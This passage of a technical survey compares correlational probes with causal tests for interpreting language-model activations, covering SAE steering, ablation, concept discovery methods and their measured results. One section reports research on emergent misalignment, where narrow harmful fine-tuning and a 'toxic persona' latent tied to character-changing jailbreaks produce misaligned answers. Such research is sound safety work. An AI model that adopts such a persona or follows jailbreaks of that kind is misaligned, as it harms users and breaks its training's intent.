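The first term, s, is the Stein residual. A regression fits one line across many prompts, while the gradient is the local slope at each prompt, and the two can differ when the function is curved. The second, c, is the omitted-variable term. Across natural prompts, other parts of the activation change along with S, so the regression coefficient on S includes their effects, but the edit changes only what the researcher chose. The third, e, is the edit-gradient covariance. It is zero for steering, which adds the same vector on every prompt. It can be nonzero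 for ablation, which makes larger edits where the latent is more active, because the model may also be more sensitive on those prompts.

Guo and colleagues give an example of each. The last column of the table below adds the exact average effect of making the edit.

| Activation | Output L | Edit | Probe-implied change ρ | Attribution α | Source of the gap | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
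| h = 1 or −1 | h³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | s = −2 | 4 |
| h = (X, X) | h₂ | add (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | c = 1 | 0 |
| h = 0 or 2 | h²/4 | subtract h | −0.5 | −1 | e = −0.5 | −0.5 |

The second row is an example of confounding. Both coordinates always hold the same number X, so the first predicts the output perfectly, but the output depends only on the second. In the third row, the probe predicts the ablation's effect exactly, but the attribution is twice as large as it should be. The three terms explain the difference between the probe and the first-order estimate, which can itself be wrong.

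The earlier example, with p = σ(2Z), combines two of the errors. For steering by one unit along E, the probe-implied change is 0.305 and the attribution is zero. The omitted-variable term accounts for 0.168 of the difference, because texts with a higher E usually have a higher Z. The Stein residual accounts for the remaining 0.137, because a straight line between the two values of p is steeper than the curve at either end.

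### How large the error is in four models

To measure these errors, Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks covered factual recall (such as capitals and birthplaces), antonyms, last letters, name completion and arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others to evaluate them. They measured the output as the log-probability of the right answer. They compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length, because a probe fitted across groups would mostly have reflected differences between answers.

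Guo and colleagues first selected latents with FDFI, a feature-importance method that uses only observed activations and outputs. For steering, the median attribution was between 2.8% and 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were each around half the size of the coefficient or larger. Noise in the estimated coefficients could also have produced small ratios, so they simulated the effect of noise alone. In each model, all 20,000 simulated medians were larger than the observed one. The coefficient and the attribution both differed reliably from zero in 141 cases, and they had opposite signs in 27 of these.

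Steering the latents with the largest coefficients tested both the coefficient and the attribution against the model's real response. The attribution was closer in all 380 cases, and the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times too large. But the steering steps were tiny, changing the answer's probability by less than 0.1% in the median case. A gradient should be accurate for steps that small, so the test is more informative about the coefficient than about the attribution.

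Attribution predicts the effects of larger steps less accurately. Guo and colleagues scaled the steps to each latent's largest observed activation. With a step of that size along the FDFI-selected latents, the attribution still had the right sign in about 95% of cases or more, but was off by more than half its own size in 4% to 24%. With steps five times as large, it was off by that much in 65% to 74%. Larger steps also made attribution much less useful for choosing latents. With small steps, ranking by attribution put the most responsive latent first in all 28 combinations of model and task. It did so in 16 at the largest observed activation and in 5 at five times that. Random choice would have been right in about 3.

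The contrast was most striking for ablation. Among ablations that changed the output, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe's prediction did in only 17% to 35%. The probe scored below chance partly because Guo and colleagues counted predictions of zero as wrong, not because most of its predictions had the opposite sign. It read only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change whenever the latent was inactive there. When Guo and colleagues fitted probes to activations averaged over all positions, almost none of the predictions were zero. The new predictions still disagreed in sign with the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases and were typically several times too large.

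In the last experiment, they used four fifths of the evaluation prompts to choose up to ten latents per task, then ablated those latents together on the remaining fifth. The table shows how much better choosing by attribution did than five other rules, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

| Rule compared with attribution | Mean advantage of attribution | Combinations of model and task in which attribution had the larger effect |
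|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.95 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference in class means | 0.72 | 24 of 28 |
| Probe coefficient | 1.06 | 28 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.49 | 23 of 28 |

The advantage over FDFI is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 1.44 after allowing for the choice of tasks, and FDFI did better on average in Gemma-2-2B. Guo and colleagues also designed this comparison after seeing their main results. Some of the advantage may arise because the attribution rule chose sets of latents whose estimated effects added up in one direction, while the other rules ignored direction, so their latents' effects could cancel. Even so, the sets chosen by probe coefficient had average effects of 0.03 standard deviations or less, against 0.31 to 2.17 for the attribution sets, so a researcher who used the coefficients would have ablated latents with little effect.

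### Perfect detection and failed steering

A direction that separates two classes perfectly can even push the output the wrong way. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matched questions about real ones. The model made up answers to about 70% of the first set, yet from layer 5 onwards a linear probe separated the two sets perfectly. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other, was 1.000.

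The difference in means between the two classes also separated them perfectly. Adding that direction made the model refuse less and make up more answers, the opposite of what should have happened if the direction controlled the model's caution. One SAE latent was active for 88% of invented names and no real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not increase refusals. Ablating the 500 neurons that best separated the two classes did not increase refusals either.

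Galeone and colleagues trace the failure to the last step of the computation. At layer 25, the model gave a probability of about 99% to "Nor", the start of the invented name, as its next token. Removing the detection direction left that prediction essentially unchanged. The direction also slightly favoured "The", a common opening for a made-up answer, over words that begin a refusal. The probe may partly detect how unfamiliar the names are, since the length of a name's input vector, before any layer has processed it, was enough to distinguish real names from invented ones with 83% accuracy. However, the model also separated well-known real things from obscure ones, so the signal probably does not reflect odd spelling alone.

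They also built a refusal direction from the output weights of words such as "No" and "cannot", and a second detection direction from the output weights of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately". The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of −0.06 with the difference in means and 0.12 with the second detection direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. The two detection directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.11, although both detected invented things almost perfectly. Very different directions can therefore work well for detection, and many of them will be useless for steering.

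For comparison, Galeone and colleagues looked at output format. The model always put its JSON answers inside markdown code fences. One direction, the difference between the output weights for an opening brace and for a fence, both detected this format and controlled it. Adding that direction removed the fences from every answer, while none of 100 random directions did. But the difference in mean activations between fenced and unfenced runs was nearly perpendicular to it. So a small angle between a detector and a known steering direction is not a reliable test of whether a behaviour can be steered, as they acknowledge.

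With the second detection direction turned 15° towards the refusal direction, refusals on new questions rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions. There was one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. It isn't clear that the rotation caused the increase, because every angle from 0° to 90° gave between 80% and 90% refusals in a trial with 20 invented things, and the larger test did not include the unrotated directions.

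A direction can affect a model's output even when steering along it barely changes the model's answers. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models questions whose stated evidence contradicts common sense, for example that smoking prevents lung cancer. Linear probes recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, moving the activation along the relevant direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Ding and Zhang also erased that direction on 30 pairs of ordinary questions with cause and effect swapped. This removed 96% of the difference between the model's next-word probabilities for the two versions, while erasing a random direction made almost no difference. The results are compatible because the steering test measured yes-or-no accuracy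 and the erasure test measured next-word probabilities. The direction helps the model distinguish the two questions, but the final "yes" or "no" also depends on something else. Copying the whole activation from a matched ordinary question corrected 57% of the wrong answers.

### Readability early in training

A readable feature might start to affect the output later in training. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this on Pythia, a family of models with published snapshots from different stages of training. The study covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between step 1,000 and step 143,000. At each point, Xun trained a probe to read the answer to simple tasks and then steered along the probe's direction.

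The probes had an AUC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 in every model. The models' own outputs took much longer to reflect the answer. In the largest model, their AUC started at 0.524 and did not pass 0.9 until the last snapshot, when it reached 0.909. Steering along the probe's direction was no more effective than steering along random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step. Steering along the probe's direction made the right answer significantly less likely in four combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps, and significantly more likely in one, the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000.

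About two of 48 such tests would cross the threshold by chance, so the single success could easily be noise. The four failures are more suggestive, because they have the same sign and all come early. According to the subtitle of Xun's paper, representations become readable before they become causal, but the experiment mainly shows that they become readable. Steering along the probe's direction was still ineffective at the end of training, even though the models had become better at the tasks, so they were presumably using other directions, or this one in combination with others.

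The tasks were also narrow contrasts between answer formats, which a probe might recognise from the wording of the prompt alone. For the two largest models, measurement noise was greater than any steering effect in the study. A replication on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results in the same direction, but under rules Xun had set in advance, two models could count only as weak support.

### What correlation is good for

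Correlation is enough for detection. A monitor that flags invented entities doesn't need a direction that controls refusal, and Xun concludes that probes are better supported as tools for detection than for control. The correlation must persist, though. In the example with E and Z, a detector based on E is right 90% of the time when the two features agree in 90% of texts, but its accuracy falls to chance if they agree in only half.

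A probe can also rule out some explanations. If a probe predicts a property no better than chance, Elazar and colleagues see no reason to test whether the model uses that property, since a model cannot use information that is absent from its activations. However, a failed linear probe rules out only linearly encoded information, and later layers may be able to use information encoded in other ways.

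Correlation is also useful for making a shortlist, as Guo and colleagues accept. The latents that Tiwari and colleagues took from the probe's list alone still changed answers several times as often as random ones. But a shortlist based on correlation will miss some influential features. Suppose features Z and W are independent, each +1 or −1 equally often, and p = σ(2ZW). Neither feature is correlated with p, because a positive Z raises p when W is positive and lowers it when W is negative. Yet setting either one to zero changes p by 0.381 in every text. Correlation also misses any feature that has the same value in every text, however much the model depends on it.

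## Finding concepts first and ranking them by their effect

The most common way to combine unsupervised search with causal testing is to do one after the other. A researcher first decomposes a large collection of activations into parts, ignoring the model's predictions, and then changes each part and measures how much the output changes. In the split model f = ψ∘φ, the first step uses only φ and the second also uses ψ.

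Finding concepts first lets researchers use one decomposition for many questions. For example, they can train an SAE once, then score its latents for their effect on sentiment, grammar or refusals. The disadvantage is that the decomposition fixes the list of candidates before anyone has measured their effects.

### COCKATIEL: factorise, then perturb

Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, applied this design to text classifiers. They start with excerpts, such as sentences of at least six words, from texts that the model assigns to one class. Running the model on n excerpts gives a matrix A with n rows, each holding the p numbers of one activation. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates A by the product of two smaller matrices:

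minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative entries in U or W

Each column of W is the direction of one concept, and each row of U lists how much of every concept one excerpt contains. Neither matrix contains negative numbers, so concepts can only add up and never cancel, which tends to leave each excerpt with few of them. A must not contain negative numbers either, so Jourdan and colleagues added a ReLU to the classification head of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Their concepts therefore come from a layer just before the output.

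To rank the concepts, they multiply the amounts in U by random masks M between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the model, which gives Y = ψ((U⊙M)Wᵀ). Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance when only Mᵢ varies, averaged over the settings of the other masks, so the index can detect redundant concepts. In the earlier max(a, b) example, ablating either complaint alone has no effect, but each has a total Sobol index of 0.6 if the masks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction between the complaints.

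The index is a share of the variance, so it doesn't show the direction or size of an effect. One concept can have an index close to 1 even if all the concepts together can move a probability only from 0.998 to 0.997. The rebuilt activations also omit the remainder A − UWᵀ, so the ranking excludes anything the factorisation didn't capture.

Jourdan and colleagues tested the ranking on a film-review classifier by removing concepts one at a time. Removing the most important concepts first affected the output faster than removing them in random order, and much faster than in reverse order. To name the concepts, they deleted words from a text and checked which deletions lowered a concept's score. The top three for the negative class were "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring/stupid movie". These nearly restate the label, as one would expect from a layer so near the output.

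A second test used 994 beer reviews in which people had marked the passages on appearance, aroma, palate and taste. The best-matching concepts located these passages with an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 47, compared with 40.9 for the best competing method, which requires training a new classifier. Jourdan and colleagues chose the best-matching concept for each aspect using the same annotations, so the scores would probably be lower on new reviews. They note that the test doesn't measure how important a concept is to the prediction.

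### Clustering more activations

Clustering is an alternative to factorisation in which every activation belongs to exactly one group. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, can produce coherent concepts, but it compares all pairs of activations and its memory use grows with the square of their number. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, avoid the comparison by learning a codebook, a fixed list of about 400 vectors in their experiments with Qwen models. A small encoder turns an activation h into a vector z, a quantiser replaces z with the nearest codebook vector q, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from q. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

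‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25‖z − q‖²

The second term keeps the encoder's outputs close to the codebook, while each codebook vector moves towards a running average of the outputs assigned to it. After training, the average of all the outputs assigned to a code becomes the concept's vector, and the concept can be named from the words assigned to that code. On news articles, one code contained the names of baseball players and another contained words about clinical drugs and cancer treatment.

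With 500,000 activations from Qwen2.5-3B, the method took about nine minutes and 2.5 GB of memory. K-means, a simpler clustering algorithm, took about seven minutes but 17.5 GB. Hierarchical clustering took about three and a half hours for 100,000 activations, needed 229 GB for 200,000, and failed beyond that.

The gain in causal influence was smaller. Yu and colleagues projected each text's assigned concept out of the activation that the model uses for its decision, then measured the change in the model's confidence. Their codebook method had the largest effect in six of nine comparisons. In RoBERTa, the three methods differed by no more than 0.02 on every dataset. The differences were clearer in Llama-2-7B, where the change on film reviews was 0.060 for the codebook, 0.041 for hierarchical clustering and 0.023 for k-means. The codebook's training objective does not reward influence, so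 there was little reason to expect a large advantage. The concept vectors are also averages of whole encoded activations, so projecting one out may remove information common to all texts along with the concept.

Yu and colleagues also compared the codebook with SAEs. On film reviews, the average change in confidence was 0.296 for the codebook and 0.058 for the SAE. But they assigned each token only to its most active latent, and they removed the average activation of the tokens sharing that latent rather than the latent's decoder direction. This is a poor test of SAE latents, because people normally ablate or steer them along their own directions.

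Clustering can represent a word that conveys both directing and disappointment only if it has a cluster for that combination, whereas an SAE can activate a separate latent for each concept. This is one reason most recent work on the two-step design starts from SAEs.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, scored SAE latents by their effect on a chosen output. They trained SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, throughout Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They added the part that the SAE failed to rebuild, ε = h − ĥ, back to every rebuilt activation. As a result, the decomposition alone does not change the model's output, which is an improvement on COCKATIEL. Keeping ε also allows the effect of the error itself to be measured.

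A latent's score is its indirect effect, the change in the output after an interchange intervention on aᵢ. For the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers", the output could be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". When there was no second input, Marks and colleagues set aᵢ to zero. They estimated the indirect effects with integrated gradients, using ten points between the two values of aᵢ. A single gradient was usually accurate, but it underestimated effects in the early layers. They kept the latents and error terms whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold, along with the strongest connections between them, and called the result a sparse feature circuit.

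For subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 of these components recovered most of the model's performance when everything else was set to its average, while about 1,500 individual neurons recovered only half. The comparison favours the circuits, because an error term counts as one component but is an entire vector and may carry a lot of information. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

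### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The most useful result in "Sparse Feature Circuits" concerns a classifier that had learned the wrong feature. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. They then applied a procedure called SHIFT:

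1. Score the latents by their effect on the classifier's accuracy on the biased data. This left 67 latents.
2. Look at the texts that activate each latent and the words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to profession. They judged 55 to be irrelevant, most of them related to gender.
3. Ablate the irrelevant latents.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data with those latents still ablated.

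They tested the results on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% means the output no longer follows gender. The last column is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
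| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating the 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After ablating 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data, though the procedure used no balanced data. Marks and colleagues also tried replacing human judgement with a rule that used the balanced data to find the 55 latents with the largest effect on gender accuracy. Profession accuracy was the same, but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9%.

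Ranking by effect reduced hundreds of thousands of latents to 67, few enough for a person to examine. A person still had to judge which ones were irrelevant, because the gender latents did cause the biased classifier's predictions and no measure of effect could have marked them as mistakes. The demonstration was easier because the researchers had introduced the gender bias themselves and knew what to look for. A subtler bias in a larger model might produce latents that nobody recognises as irrelevant.

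### Input scores and output scores

A researcher who wants to steer a model towards a concept usually picks a latent by reading the texts that activate it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) show why this often fails. They normalise a latent's decoder direction, multiply it by the model's final output matrix, and list the 20 tokens with the highest values. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which tokens the direction would promote if later layers left the activation unchanged. They then compute two scores.

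The input score starts from up to 100 sentences that activate the latent. It is the fraction of their most strongly activating tokens that also appear in the list of 20. The output score requires an intervention. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the researcher greatly amplifies the latent. If p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is that token's rank and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, then

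P = (1 − r/V)·p

output score = P(with amplification) − P(without)

In samples of 100 latents per layer from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Latents in the last third tended to show the reverse, and few latents scored highly on both. For example, a latent in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it had no useful effect, and eventually the model began repeating "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

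Discarding latents with output scores below 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a short steered text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Some of that gain arises because the output score and the measure of success both count the same 20 tokens. The benchmark AxBench is a more independent test because another language model grades the steered text for fluency, relevance and use of the concept. In Gemma-2-9B, requiring an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average grade from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, on a scale from 0 to 2.

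Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but their baseline is the SAE grades reported by AxBench, which were lower than those from their own unfiltered run. Compared with that run, the improvement was 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Filtering also raises the average by dropping the concepts whose latents steer badly, while the published grades for other methods cover all the concepts. A researcher who needs one of the dropped concepts learns only that its latent probably won't work.

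The output score also measures a narrow kind of influence. Latents in the middle layers often scored low on both measures, and Arad and colleagues suggest they play intermediate roles. Such a latent could strongly affect a yes-or-no answer without promoting any of its 20 listed tokens after "In my experience,".

### Selecting latents by correlation

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) reports useful steering from latents selected by correlation, which should work badly if measured effects are much more informative than activations. For each latent, it computes the correlation between the latent's activation while the model is writing an answer and whether the answer is correct. During generation, it then adds the directions of the selected latents, each multiplied by that latent's average activation on correct answers.

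There are three versions of the method, and they differ in how much they test by intervention. CorrSteer-S uses the one latent with the highest correlation, and CorrSteer-A uses the best latent from every layer. Neither checks a latent's effect before including it. CorrSteer-P starts with the latents from CorrSteer-A, steers with them on validation data, and keeps only those that improve on the unsteered model. The results for Gemma-2-2B include a multiple-choice knowledge exam (MMLU), ambiguous questions that test for social bias (BBQ), and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K):

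| Test | Unsteered | CorrSteer-S | CorrSteer-A | CorrSteer-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2% | 53.0% | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 59.5% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| GSM8K | 54.4% | 53.6% | 40.3% | 53.1% |

Choosing latents by correlation alone was therefore good enough on MMLU, while testing them helped on BBQ and prevented most of the damage on mathematics. In Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of 31 latents passed the test for MMLU, but only 5 of 31 passed for a harder version of the exam. Most of the best-correlated latents for the harder exam did not help when amplified, which agrees with Guo, Li and Chen's finding that correlation is a poor guide to the effect of an edit.

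Cho and colleagues ran two controls, one with shuffled correctness labels and one with random latents. Accuracy on MMLU fell to about 6% in both. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the steering had evidently stopped the model from giving valid answers, although they describe the result as close to chance. Since steering with arbitrary latents at these strengths can do this much damage, doing better than the controls is a low standard for correlated latents.

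Some of the MMLU gain may also come from better formatting. In one run, CorrSteer-A scored 56.3%, but the unsteered model scored 55.4% when forced to answer with A, B, C or D. Cho and colleagues reply that steering with only the latents for subjects such as medicine and mathematics preserved 89% of the average gain. Formatting latents are therefore unlikely to explain the gain, though latents with other labels could still make the model more likely to give a valid letter.

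These interventions show that adding the latents can improve the answers, but not that the unsteered model relies on those latents when it answers correctly. Establishing that would require ablating them. Subtracting the latents most associated with wrong answers, one per layer, lowered accuracy on the unambiguous BBQ questions from 75% to 12% instead of raising it.

Testing latents one at a time may not produce the best combination either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares several rankings and finds that adding more of the top latents doesn't consistently improve steering under any of them. Replacing the lower half of a selection with random latents ranked near the cut-off sometimes worked better than the original. A few random replacements would do better by luck, but because steering doesn't improve steadily as latents are added, some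 highly ranked latents seem to contribute little or interfere with the others.

### Better labels for SAE latents

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make a stronger case for selecting latents by what activates them. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they computed the fraction of each post's tokens on which it was active, then looked for tags that this fraction predicted well. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best matches per forum.

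On several forums, these latents steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. In one example of successful steering, the model's "alcohol" latent was amplified. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking.

The full title claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They outperformed some, but prompting is also a simple baseline and still worked better overall. The tags were also easier concepts than AxBench's original labels, since prompting also did better on them. The method failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

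Surprisingly, dropping the output-score filter made little difference. The latents Jørgensen and Hansen chose by correlation with tags usually had the expected effect, although they caution that causality "cannot be taken for granted given a correlation". This is possibly because the concepts were topics. Text about baseball tends to continue with more text about baseball, so a latent that detects the topic is likely to help the model predict the next words. Detecting an invented country has no such link to refusing to answer a question about it, and Galeone and colleagues found that a perfect detector of invented countries failed to steer. The output score may also add less when the labels are accurate, because a latent with the wrong label will appear to steer badly even if it has a large effect.

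### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

Researchers at OpenAI used the two-step design in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to study emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow harmful task makes a language model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. They compared a large model's SAE activations before and after such training, ranked the latents by how much their activation changed, and tested the top-ranked latents by steering.

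Latent number 10 steered the original model most strongly towards misalignment. The training documents that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activated on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that gave the assistant a different character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent.

Inducing harmful behaviour in the original model by amplifying a latent shows that the latent can cause it. Showing that the retrained model's behaviour depends on the latent also requires suppressing it in that model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered four open-weight models in both directions. Amplifying single latents in previously well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering misaligned models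 the other way returned their rates of misaligned answers almost to the original levels. Together, these results are much better evidence than either the change in activation or one-way steering.

Ranking latents by how much their activations changed could still have missed important ones. Further training changes the layers after the SAE as well as those before it, so a latent could become more influential because later layers respond to it differently, even if its own activation stays the same.

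### Concepts that the decomposition misses or splits

Even an accurate ranking can include only the concepts that have already been found. The SAEs of Marks and colleagues left 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Some of that missing information matters to the output, since removing the residual stream's error terms damaged the model's performance. A high score for an error term shows that the SAE missed something influential but doesn't identify what it missed.

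Several decompositions may also fit the same activations equally well in practice, even when sparsity is required, and some may capture noise (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Concept Component Analysis*). The choice between them can change the ranking. For example, the activation (2, 1) can be rebuilt exactly from the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), or from (2, 1) and (1, 2). If the model's output is L = h₁ − h₂, removing the first concept in the first pair changes L by −2, and removing the second changes it by +1. With the second pair, the activation consists entirely of the first concept, so removing that concept changes L by −1 and removing the second has no effect.

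SAEs often split a general concept into several narrower latents, particularly when the dictionary is large. Suppose removing "complaint" would lower the logit for "negative" by 2 in every review that contains a complaint. If the SAE has ten latents for different kinds of complaint, each active in a tenth of those reviews, each latent's average effect is only 0.2, and all ten would rank below an undivided concept with an average effect of 0.3. Someone who recognises that the ten latents represent one concept can ablate them together, but only if the latents make the shortlist.

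Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs where the general one applies, and the sparsity penalty can make this more likely. Let u and v be perpendicular directions of length one, u for complaints and v for criticism of the acting, and suppose v never occurs without u. An SAE could represent a complaint about the acting, u + v, with two latents of strength 1, at a penalty of 2λ. A single latent with direction (u + v)/√2 and strength √2 would rebuild the activation equally well, at a penalty of about 1.41λ.

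With the sparser solution, the "complaint" latent is inactive for complaints about acting but active for other complaints. Ablating it in reviews that criticise the acting therefore changes nothing, even if the model's prediction depends entirely on u. Ablating the acting latent does change the prediction, because it removes u along with v. The ranking then credits acting with an effect that comes from complaints in general.

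## Training concepts to have a large effect on predictions

The model's predictions can guide the search for concepts, instead of being used only to rank the concepts afterwards. Ranking cannot recover a concept that the search missed or merged with another. ConceptSHAP, the method of Yeh and colleagues, learns concepts that preserve the information needed to make the predictions. HI-Concept extends it with a loss that favours concepts whose removal changes the predictions.

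### ConceptSHAP

Both methods train a concept model, a small network that compresses an activation into a few concept scores and then rebuilds the activation from them. Yeh and colleagues represent each concept by a vector cᵢ, and scale both this vector and the activation h to length one. The concept's score is their dot product, unless that falls below a threshold β:

sᵢ = cᵢ·h if cᵢ·h ≥ β, otherwise 0

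The threshold is used because a low dot product means only that the input is not close to the concept. A two-layer network g with 500 hidden units rebuilds the activation from the scores, ĥ = g(s₁, …, sₘ). The original model's later layers then compute a prediction, ψ(ĥ), from the rebuilt activation.

Training adjusts the concept vectors and g, but not ψ, to maximise

log ψ(ĥ)_y + λ₁N − λ₂D

Here ψ(ĥ)_y is the probability of the correct label y. N is the average similarity between each concept and the K text excerpts closest to it, and D is the average similarity between different concepts. Raising N brings each concept closer to excerpts that a person can read, and lowering D makes the concepts more distinct.

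Yeh and colleagues then measure completeness, the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that survives the compression:

η = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance)

They applied the method to a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy and found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. With chance at 50%, this means that predictions from the concept scores alone were about 89% accurate. Even when completeness is high, the concept model and the original can disagree on individual texts, because the formula compares both with the correct labels. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of texts.

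To divide the completeness among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value from game theory. This is the average increase in completeness from adding a concept, taken over every order in which one could add them all:

value of concept i = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other concepts. Suppose concept A alone has a completeness of 0.6, concept B alone 0.5, and the two together 0.9. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.5. B's value is 0.4, and the two values add up to 0.9.

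These values measure how much a concept helps to recover the labels, which can differ from how much it affects the predictions. Among the four film-review concepts, the first covered direct attacks such as "awful in my opinion" and had a value of 0.280. The second covered milder negative wording, often with words such as "not" and "too", and had a value of 0.306. Yeh and colleagues added five typical phrases for one concept to the end of every test review and ran the original classifier. Its average score, where 1 is positive, fell from 0.516 to 0.103 for the first concept but only to 0.364 for the second. They suggest that the second concept contributes more to completeness, despite its smaller effect, because it helps to recognise weakly negative reviews. This test has the advantage of using the original classifier, but the added phrases may change many features besides the intended concept.

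### The two losses that HI-Concept adds

Zhao and colleagues introduced HI-Concept in 2023. A revised version by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, added experiments on Llama-7B and replaced the human study. HI-Concept keeps ConceptSHAP's scores, its network g and its regulariser, the part of the objective made up of N and D. It changes the target of the prediction loss from the correct label to the model's own output:

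L_pred = −Σ_b ψ(h)_b log ψ(ĥ)_b

where b runs over the labels. This is a better target for an explanation, because the concept model now has to reproduce the original model's mistakes as well.

The first new loss, auto-encoding, penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, which has d coordinates:

L_enc = (1/d)‖h − ĥ‖²

It is meant to keep the activations realistic enough that removing a concept is meaningful. It doesn't guarantee this, because it compares real activations only with rebuilt ones from which no concept has been removed.

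The causality loss is the negative of the change in the prediction after setting a concept's score to zero:

L_cau = −Σ |ψ(g(s with sᵢ = 0)) − ψ(g(s))|

The sum runs over the texts and over the set of concepts to remove. Training minimises the total:

L = L_pred + L_reg + λₑL_enc + λ_cL_cau

L_reg is −λ₁N + λ₂D, with λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.5. Zhao and colleagues set both λₑ and λ_c to 1, except for BERT on film reviews, where they set λ_c to 3. They warn that a higher λ_c usually increases the concepts' effects on predictions but makes the concept model less faithful.

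They train in two stages because the prediction and causality losses conflict. For the first 50 of 100 epochs, they leave out the causality loss so that the concept model learns to reproduce the original model. They then add the causality loss and train only the concept vectors. They exempt one concept from this loss so that it can hold context needed to rebuild the activation, and they leave that concept out of the explanations. After training, they discard concepts that have almost no effect.

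The two versions of the paper define the set of concepts to remove differently, and each is internally inconsistent. The 2023 version leaves the choice open in the definition and recommends random selection in a footnote, while the 2024 version makes random removal part of the definition. But both versions state in their experimental settings that training removed the concept most similar to the input. The appendices of both recommend removing concepts at random with a probability of 0.2, because always removing the strongest one can make the effects very uneven.

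### One training step

Suppose an activation is h = (0.8, 0.6), the later layers compute the probability of "negative" as ψ(h) = σ(3h₁), and only two of ten concepts score above the threshold, c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (0, 1). Suppose also that g has learned to return (0.875s₁, s₂). In the second stage, a training step goes as follows:

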